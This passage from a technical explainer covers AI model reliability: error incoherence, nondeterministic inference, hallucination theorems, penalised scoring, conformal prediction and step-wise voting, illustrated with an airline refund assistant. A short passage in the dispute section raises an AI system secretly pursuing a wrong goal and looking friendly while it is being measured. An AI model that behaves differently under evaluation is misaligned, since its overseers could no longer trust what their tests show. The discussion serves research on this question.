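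mean of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + mean of |f − f̄|²,

where y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, f is the model's list of probabilities on one run, and f̄ is the average of those lists over all runs. The main results use a related formula based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, but both versions showed the same pattern. The study then defines

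error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error, with the sums running over all questions.

A value of 0 means the model repeats every error exactly, and a value of 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repaired software in SWE-bench, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The study took at least 30 samples per question. For the software tasks, it recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

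In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. Larger reasoning budgets, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in most models.

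Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy and did not appear in the Llama 3 family. In another of the study's experiments, very small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so randomness made up more of the remaining error.

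Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling, or averaging several answers, with o4-mini on science questions. As theory predicts, averaging E answers reduced variance in proportion to 1/E and left bias unchanged, with E as high as 32. They warn that ensembling is often impractical for agents, whose actions may be impossible to undo. The refund assistant could average its calculations before it pays, but not the payments themselves.

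### A measure that rises as the model improves

The simplest case shows what error-incoherence measures. Suppose a model answers one question correctly with probability p, and an evaluator scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average score is p, so

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- incoherence = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

If the model's accuracy on this question improves from 50% to 90%, its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The study scored each software test this way. When a question has several options, incoherence also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. A model that never picks the right option but chooses evenly among three wrong ones has an incoherence of one third under the squared-error formula.

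Over many questions, incoherence separates random failures from systematic ones. The steady agent, which always solves the same 80 requests out of 100, has an incoherence of 0. The erratic agent, which solves each request 80% of the time, has an incoherence of 0.8. But both fail equally often, so the airline needs the error rate as well as the incoherence.

This arithmetic complicates the finding about model size. If a larger model gets a hard question right 60% of the time instead of 30%, incoherence on that question doubles because the model has improved. On easy questions, incoherence can fall as a model improves, because once it solves nearly all of them every time, the few errors left may be ones it always makes. The finding about reasoning length is harder to explain this way, because longer and shorter attempts at the same question were about equally accurate.

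### The dispute over the study

Critics objected first to the word "incoherent", which ordinarily describes an agent that undermines its own efforts. Under the study's definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and an excellent model whose rare mistakes are random is almost completely incoherent. A good poker player, who varies their play on purpose, might also count as incoherent. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that "error consistency across samples" would be closer to what they had measured.

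A second objection was that answers may vary more after long reasoning because of the question, whatever model is answering it. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments can justify more. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out, so the comparison supports a correlation between longer reasoning and more varied answers, but not the claim that longer reasoning makes a model erratic.

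Another critic argued that the measure merges three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of something it read early in the task, never look up a fact it needed, or have all the relevant information and still choose wrongly. To separate them, the critic proposed that an engineer first repeat the important information just before the decision. In the refund assistant, this might mean restating the fare type before the amount is calculated. If the error disappears, the agent had lost track of the information. If it persists, the engineer gives the agent a way to ask for more information. Errors that remain after both changes are bad choices. The critic expected most failures to be the first kind but had not run the test.

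Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, apologised for parts of the blog post that accompanied the paper, calling them sloppy. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. But Sohl-Dickstein defended the measure, which describes the mix of errors rather than how many there are. He pointed out that AI companies work to reduce the total without trying to change the mix. A system that secretly pursued a wrong goal would make consistent errors, which the measure would count as bias. The study's main critic, however, had told another commenter that such a system might look friendly, and its errors random, for as long as anyone was measuring it.

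The dispute is mostly about what future systems will do. An engineer can report bias and variance separately for each kind of request without settling the dispute.

### Making the output repeatable

Some variation between runs comes from deliberate random sampling. Developers can remove it by always taking the most likely token, or make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws. The output may still vary because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. With four significant digits, for example, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001.

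In September 2025, He and collaborators at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported that varying server load is "the primary reason" nearly all language-model services give varying output (quoted in Willison, 2025; summarised in *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips (GPUs) for finishing their work in an unpredictable order. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the result. Each calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but customers cannot control who else is using the server. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

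The lab solved this by rewriting the main calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this *batch-invariant* computation gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs of a Qwen3 model. Morph, a software vendor, reports in its summary *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) that there were 80 different outputs without it.

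*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the method for making output repeatable slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and that results can still differ between types of chip. Later systems try to limit the slowdown to where repeatability is needed. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, checks it, and goes back when the check finds a mismatch. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size instead of rewriting the calculations, and protects only the requests that need repeatable output.

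Repeatable output lets an engineer replay a failed refund exactly to diagnose it, but it does not make the answer right. Suppose the assistant gives the correct deadline a probability of 40% and an outdated one 60%. Random sampling shows the wrong deadline to 60% of customers, while deterministic inference shows it to everyone who sends the same message, which turns a random error into a systematic one. If the probabilities were reversed, deterministic inference would eliminate the error for that message. But other customers would still word their requests differently, and the contradictions that Faghih and colleagues found all occurred under deterministic decoding.

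### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. *Position* (2026) argues for making self-consistency an explicit goal of training. In *RoParQ* (2025), training on paraphrased questions made small models about as consistent as much larger ones. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses a method that doesn't require an answer key. It collects a model's answers to several versions of a prompt and trains the model towards the majority answer. Agreement and accuracy scores improved across 11 datasets. But when the majority answer is wrong, this method trains the model to give that wrong answer every time.

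Yoon and colleagues based their training for negation on the cause they had found. The more confident the model was in its original answer, the larger the shift away from that answer the training requires. This reduced the failures and harmed the model's other abilities less than standard training methods did.

Training for agreement alone can go badly wrong. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. Its training penalised any difference between the probabilities it gave for two paraphrases. The penalty is zero whenever the two match, whatever the answer, and the model learned to give the same answer, such as "yes", to every question. The researchers fixed this by adding a second term:

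L = L(consistency) + λ L(accuracy),

where λ sets how much weight accuracy gets. The second term needs correct answers from outside the model.

The refund assistant needs them as well. If nobody updates its copy of the refund policy, it can give the old deadline on every run, however the request is worded, and apply that deadline at every step. It would then pass all three tests of coherence. If 20 requests a day fell under the changed rule, it could get all 20 wrong with an error-incoherence of zero, and only a comparison with the current policy would reveal the mistake.

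## Reducing the model's errors and getting it to say when it does not know

The refund assistant states an outdated deadline as confidently as a current one. Its developers can reduce its errors by giving the model better information. They can also get it to abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. How well either method works depends on why the model produces falsehoods.

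### Why a base model produces falsehoods

A base model is a language model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. As an illustration, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

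Their argument compares generating valid statements with sorting statements into valid and false. In the sorting test, half the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can act as a sorter, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The sorter accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

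error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the source text that does.

The proof treats the sorter's two kinds of mistake separately. If the sorter accepts a falsehood, the model generates that falsehood with a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. The same falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the sorter's. If the sorter rejects valid statements, some of the source text lies below the cut-off, and a calibrated model must place an equal share of its output there. The valid statements in that share have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and falsehoods make up the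 rest.

A version of the theorem covers replies to questions. A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If the sorter misclassifies 10% of replies, a calibrated model gives a false reply at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or about 19%, of the time.

Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If the model gave too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training makes adjustments of this kind.

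### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) calculated how often a base model must get such facts wrong. They used Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample estimates the share of further observations that will be new. If 20% of the facts in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source will be new. About the same share of a calibrated model's output will be statements that were not in its training text. The model has no basis for distinguishing the true ones from the false, and nearly all are false.

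The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, H is the number of similar falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. It assumes that

- the documents are independent samples from a source that does not change
- each document contains at most one such fact, and all of them are true
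- there are far more falsehoods than facts
- the training text gives no clue as to which unseen statements are true, so all are equally likely to be (a weaker version relaxes this)
- the model writes freely, without a prompt.

The third assumption is hard to meet. For birthdays, F/H is 1/364, so the formula subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the theorem in this form implies nothing about them. This form suits facts with an enormous number of false variants, such as who ate what, where and when. The 2025 paper's version allows for prompts and abstentions, and for birthdays it subtracts only 2/364 instead. With a billion training examples, 20% of which are facts that appear only once, a calibrated base model would get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model comes close to this minimum, so the true minimum cannot be much higher.

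### What the theorems do not prove

Neither theorem shows that a finished product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood. It is also badly calibrated in the theorems' sense, because its output does not resemble the source text. Further training can move a language model in the same direction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accordingly calls hallucinations avoidable, since a model can abstain, although accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. (A separate theorem, that every computable model must err somewhere, does not depend on calibration.)

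The theorems also leave many hallucinations unexplained. Language models often invent references to articles, yet most articles appear many times in the training text, on publication lists and in other articles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store them all. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models receive text as tokens rather than letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right.

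The refund assistant's main facts are in a policy document and a booking database. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must misstate a document it has been given, because a checker could compare the reply with the document and reject any mismatch. The theorems therefore set no minimum for such errors.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. An accuracy test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might give it less credit than an answer containing factual errors.

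*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, shows the effect on two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of the rest. When GPT-5-mini was instructed to always make its best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its errors to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so abstaining had mostly been sensible.

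The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction names a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. At 95% it would expect 0.5 points and should answer.

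An airline can derive its threshold t from its costs. Suppose that each refund the assistant handles correctly saves $5 of staff time and each one it gets wrong costs $495. A wrong answer costs 99 times what a right one saves, so t is 99/100. The rule only works if the model's confidence is accurate, because a model that assigns 99.9% confidence to every answer would answer every time, however often it was wrong.

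School exams have long used penalties for wrong answers. If a model's prompt doesn't state the penalty, it gives no indication of how much caution the test rewards, and the best score goes to whichever model happens to have the right amount. Stating the penalty lets a single model do well whatever the penalty's size, by adjusting how often it abstains.

### Testing the scoring rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in four models. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores, one of which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers.

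| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model, with ratios ranging from about two to one for Gemini 3 Pro to about four to one for GPT-5. In a ranking by accuracy, all four models would still score lower, because the check also removed some right answers. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the check improved every model's score, raising GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. The remaining wrong answers were ones the check could not catch, because the model judged that its two replies agreed.

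The models were also overconfident. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

The experiment did not retrain any model, so it shows that a more cautious system would score better under the scoring rule, but not that developers who adopted the rule would produce such a system. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains well when given a threshold might still guess when a user asks a question without one.

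### Why models answer when they have reason to abstain

A model may answer a question even though it carries a signal that the question is unanswerable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, each of which mixed answerable questions with one kind of unanswerable question: those with no definite answer, those about a text that did not contain the answer, and those that required several documents, one of which was missing.

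Nguyen and colleagues used the scores that a model computes for the first token of its reply to predict whether it would answer or abstain. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Insufficient evidence". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

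The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had information about what they could not answer. It distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But it was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, with individual models averaging from 11% to 41%.

A transformer, the type of network used here, passes its input through a series of layers, and each component adds to a running total. By scaling components up and down, the researchers found that a small group, typically about 5% of them, largely determined the margin. Components that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components reduced unwarranted answers from 30% to 20% but raised needless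 abstentions from 32% to 42%.

A better approach was to train a small separate network to read this group's signals and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision in 81.4% of cases, against 69.2% for the model's own margin. Needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. If the test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as these averages imply, unwarranted answers fell only from about 30% to 25%, so most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. The method also improved decisions on two question sets it had not been trained on, and on two larger models.

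The study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. The method also needs access to the network's internal signals, so an airline that rents a closed model over the internet could not use it.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, scores models from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and refusals leave it unchanged. This scoring corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. After its release in September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

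Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%. Together with its score of 43, this implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 73% of those it did not get right. The same calculation gives 86% for GPT-5.5, which had an accuracy of 57%. The best models now know more, but they still usually guess when they do not know. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, Fable 5.1 would total −149 points per 100 questions, although it had not been told to be that cautious.

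Artificial Analysis calls this share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right the "hallucination rate". At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%, less than a third of GPT-5's. The lowest rate in the later results was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little unless the model's accuracy is also reported.

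These questions are difficult, and the rates do not apply to routine refunds. But the same weakness appears in other tests. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which leading models did not reliably decline to answer when a question had a false premise or left out necessary information, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem.

### Retrieving documents before answering

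Retrieval gives the model relevant documents to read, so that it does not have to rely on what it absorbed in training. The developers first split their documents into passages. A second network, an embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a customer writes, the software converts the message into a vector q and compares it with each passage's vector d:

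similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

A retrieval system finds the passages most similar to the user's question and puts them into the model's input with an instruction to answer from them. An airline that changes its refund policy then only has to replace a document, not retrain the model.

Retrieval can select the wrong passage because a passage can be similar in meaning to the question without being relevant to it. The rule for refundable fares closely resembles the rule for non-refundable ones, and last year's policy resembles this year's. Restricting the search by fare type and date, using ordinary database fields, avoids many of these mix-ups.

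The model can also misread the right passage. Kalai and Vempala note that models add facts that are not in a source document even when instructed to use only that document. Suppose retrieval finds the right rule for 99.5% of requests and the model then applies it correctly 99.5% of the time. The whole step succeeds 99.0% of the time, the rate assumed for each of the assistant's steps. To find out whether retrieval or reading is failing, an engineer can paste the correct passage into the input by hand and see which errors remain, since those are reading errors.

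In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested retrieval-based legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Their measurement is the best known, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Some of the hallucinated answers cited a real source that did not support the claim, which is harder for a reader to notice than an invented case.

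Two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2026 simulate retrieval failures. In the first, the text looks relevant but lacks the answer. In the second, a necessary document is missing. The margin detected these gaps with widely varying success. Its discrimination was only 0.64 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first set, but 0.91 for a Qwen model with 9 billion on the second. An airline would therefore have to test its own model on requests with the relevant rule removed.

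Kalai and colleagues add that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, an accuracy test still rewards guessing over saying "I don't know".

### Choosing which requests to answer

In selective prediction, the system answers only when a confidence score is above a threshold and passes everything else to a person. The score might be the model's stated confidence, the agreement between repeated answers, or a measure of its internal signals. Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more work for staff.

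Suppose the refund assistant's score flags 150 of its 1,000 daily requests, including 90 of the 96 failures. Staff handle the flagged requests, and the assistant makes 6 errors in the other 850. If one failure in ten still leads to a wrong payment, the airline makes about 6 wrong payments per 10,000 requests instead of 96. This is a large improvement, but still six times the target. It also depends on how well the score separates failures from successes, since a score unrelated to the errors would flag only about 14 of the 96.

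### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off with a guarantee. It works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The airline could use it to determine the fare type as follows.

1. Collect past requests that the model was not trained on and for which staff have established the right fare type. Suppose there are n = 999.
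2. Give each request a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right fare type. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
3. Choose the error allowance α, say 1%, and sort the scores. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here that is 1,000 × 0.99, the 990th smallest score.
4. For a new request, keep every fare type whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
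5. If exactly one fare type remains, proceed with it. Otherwise, pass the request to a person.

Suppose the 990th score is 0.85. The software then keeps every fare type to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns 0.80 to "non-refundable", 0.12 to "refundable" and 0.08 to "transferable", the software keeps only the first and the assistant continues. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, it keeps two and a person decides.

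The guarantee is that the set of remaining fare types contains the right one with a probability of at least 1 − α:

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds if the old and new requests are exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new request's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among the old scores, so it falls within the first 990 at least 99% of the time. A poor model also satisfies the guarantee, but its sets are larger and it passes more requests to staff.

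The 99% is an average over possible samples of 999 requests as well as over new requests. For a particular sample, the true rate will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 99%.

The guarantee also applies to all requests taken together, so the error rate among those the assistant answers can be higher. Out of 1,000 requests, the right fare type will be missing from about 10 sets. If the assistant answers only 200 requests and all 10 misses are among them, it gets 5% of those answers wrong.

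A free-text reply has too many possible versions to list, but a related method, conformal risk control, can set a confidence threshold below which the system declines to answer. With 999 checked cases and a 1% allowance for wrong answers, the engineer chooses the lowest threshold at which the system would have answered no more than 9 cases wrongly. Under the same assumption of exchangeability, the expected share of new requests that the system answers wrongly is at most 1%.

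The airline's target of one wrong payment in 10,000 requests makes either method much more demanding, since the smallest usable sample is 9,999 checked requests. With exactly that many, the conformal cut-off is the highest score, so one mistake by a clerk could set it. If the clerk recorded a fare type to which the model had given almost no probability, the cut-off would be so high that nearly every set would contain several fare types, and staff would have to handle nearly every request.

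### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee holds only while new requests resemble the old ones and the model stays the same. The airline might introduce a new fare, a storm might bring thousands of unusual claims, or the model's supplier might release an update that changes its probabilities. The calculation does not detect such changes, so the airline has to keep checking a random sample of recent decisions and recalculating the cut-off. The sample has to include requests that the assistant handled itself, because the ones it passed to staff are mostly difficult and do not represent the whole.

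Even when nothing changes, the guarantee does not hold for each kind of request separately. Suppose 5% of requests concern bereavement fares. If the method missed the right fare type in 20% of those and in none of the others, the overall error rate would still be 1%. The airline's reports would show that it had met its allowance, even though all the errors affected grieving customers.

The airline can calculate a separate cut-off for each kind of request, so that the guarantee applies within each kind. Each kind needs at least 99 checked cases at a 1% allowance and at least 9,999 at an allowance of one in 10,000. A fare type that accounts for 1% of the assistant's requests comes up ten times a day, so collecting 9,999 cases would take almost three years, and the refund policy would have to stay the same throughout.

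## Splitting a task into steps and voting on each

Passing doubtful requests to staff reduces the refund assistant's errors, but it takes staff time. The airline can use computing time instead, by running each step several times and acting only when enough of the runs give the same answer.

Engineers have long used voting to build dependable machines from unreliable parts. Suppose three sensors each fail 1% of the time, and a simple circuit passes on whatever at least two of them report. If the failures are independent, the circuit's output is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. This method suits hardware because parts wear out separately. Software failures come from design mistakes, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the benefit depends on how independent those failures are.

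The simplest form of voting with language models is *self-consistency*, in which the developer samples several chains of reasoning for the same question and takes the most common final answer. It works well for the erratic agent, which solves each request 80% of the time. The most common answer from five runs would be right 94% of the time if all the wrong runs gave the same answer. The steady agent would stay at 80%, because it always fails the same 20 requests out of 100.

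Real models fall between the two. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that self-consistency raised small models' score on school mathematics from 74% to 81%, but on contest problems only from 11.7% to 12.5%. Voting can only select the answer a model gives most often, and on the contest problems that answer was probably seldom right.

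### How MAKER works

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that votes after every step, whereas self-consistency votes on finished answers.

1. The developers split the task into the smallest possible steps, and a separate model call handles each one. The call receives the instructions and the current state of the task but not the history, because models become less reliable as their input grows.
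2. For each step, the software samples answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. That answer becomes the input to the next step.
3. The software discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format and samples another. It does not try to repair the reply, since a formatting mistake often accompanies muddled reasoning.

To calculate how often the vote goes right, suppose that a step has one right answer, which the model gives with probability p, and one wrong answer. Any series of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The right answer has k more votes than the wrong one in the original series and k fewer in the mirror image, so the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair. The right answer therefore wins the step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),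 and a task of s steps succeeds with probability

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

Voting requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one. The worst case is when all the wrong votes go to the same answer, because the right answer wins more easily when they are split among several.

When failures are rare, the chance of failing the whole task is about s × ((1 − p)/p)^k. At p = 0.99, raising k by one divides that chance by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required k therefore grows only with the logarithm of s. For a 95% chance of finishing without an error, k must be 2 for ten steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion.

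Small steps also keep down the cost of voting. If one call handled m steps, two calls would rarely produce the same m right answers, so the software would need many more samples before any answer built up a lead. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, handling m steps per call instead of one multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m − 1), where p is the chance of getting a single step right. At p = 0.99, this factor is about 2.7 for blocks of 100 steps and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

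### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more.

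The researchers first estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of steps and projected what the full run would cost with each. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made fewer errors per step but would have cost far more. At an error rate of about one in 1,000, the formula gives only a 35% chance of completing the puzzle at k = 2, but 99.9% at k = 3. The researchers set k to 3, and MAKER made every move correctly.

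Unexpectedly, discarding bad replies helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there should have been no more than one or two such steps in the whole run, but there were many more when the software accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate.

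Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong replies the model mistook the first disk in the list, number 14, for the top one. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, where the top disk was actually number 2. The wrong votes split between two answers that made this same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently. An ordinary program that checked moves against the puzzle's rules would have rejected both without a vote.

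### What made the result possible

Every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can carry out a known plan, which Meyerson and colleagues distinguish from devising one.

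Each step also had exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so the software could count votes by comparing text and the researchers could measure p before the run.

The errors were also nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step failed both times. This rules out strong correlation, but a sample of 10,000 could easily miss a fault that affects one step in 10,000, and the full puzzle would contain about 100 such steps. They also found that a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and they warn that a single such step can make a long task fail.

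A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. The researchers accept this, since they wanted to find out whether the reliability of language models can be scaled up. But an engineer with rules this exact would write the program.

### Voting on refunds

The refund assistant also follows a fixed plan. Several of its ten steps have a single right answer that software can compare across runs, such as the fare type, the deadline or the amount. For the payment step, the runs can vote on the payment instruction, and ordinary software can then send the money once. Suppose for simplicity that voting works on all ten steps and that the model gets each one right 99% of the time. The last column of the table also assumes that on 0.1% of steps the model always gives the same wrong answer.

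| Lead required (k) | Model calls per request | Failed requests if errors are independent | Failed requests if 0.1% of steps mislead the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 2 | about 20 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | about 31 | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 4 | about 41 | 0.00001% | 1.0% |

If errors are independent, about one request in 1,000 fails at k = 2. If one failure in ten still leads to a wrong payment, that is about one wrong payment in 10,000 requests, roughly the airline's target. At k = 3, about one request in 100,000 fails, but this takes three times as much computation as a single run.

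Voting on finished requests would take more calls to reach about the same reliability. The assistant gets a whole request right 90.4% of the time. If every wrong run gave the same result, repeating the whole request until one result led by three votes would take about 37 calls and leave 1.2 failures in 1,000. Voting on each step leaves slightly fewer failures with 20 calls.

A few misleading steps would make these results much worse. If the wrong answer is more likely than the right one on 0.1% of steps, about 1% of requests contain such a step, and with enough votes nearly all of those requests fail. This would cause about ten wrong payments in 10,000 requests, ten times the target. On these steps, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time at k = 3 and under 2% at k = 10.

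A close vote is a useful warning, so the software can pass a request to a person if no answer leads by three after five votes. With p = 0.99 on every step, staff would receive about nine requests a day. This would catch many steps where the model's answers vary, but not an outdated refund deadline that the model gives on every run, because that answer would win after three votes.

### Separately written programs that fail together

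Software engineers faced the same difficulty decades ago. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method was expensive and was used mostly in safety-critical systems, but people are trying it again because language models have made extra versions cheap.

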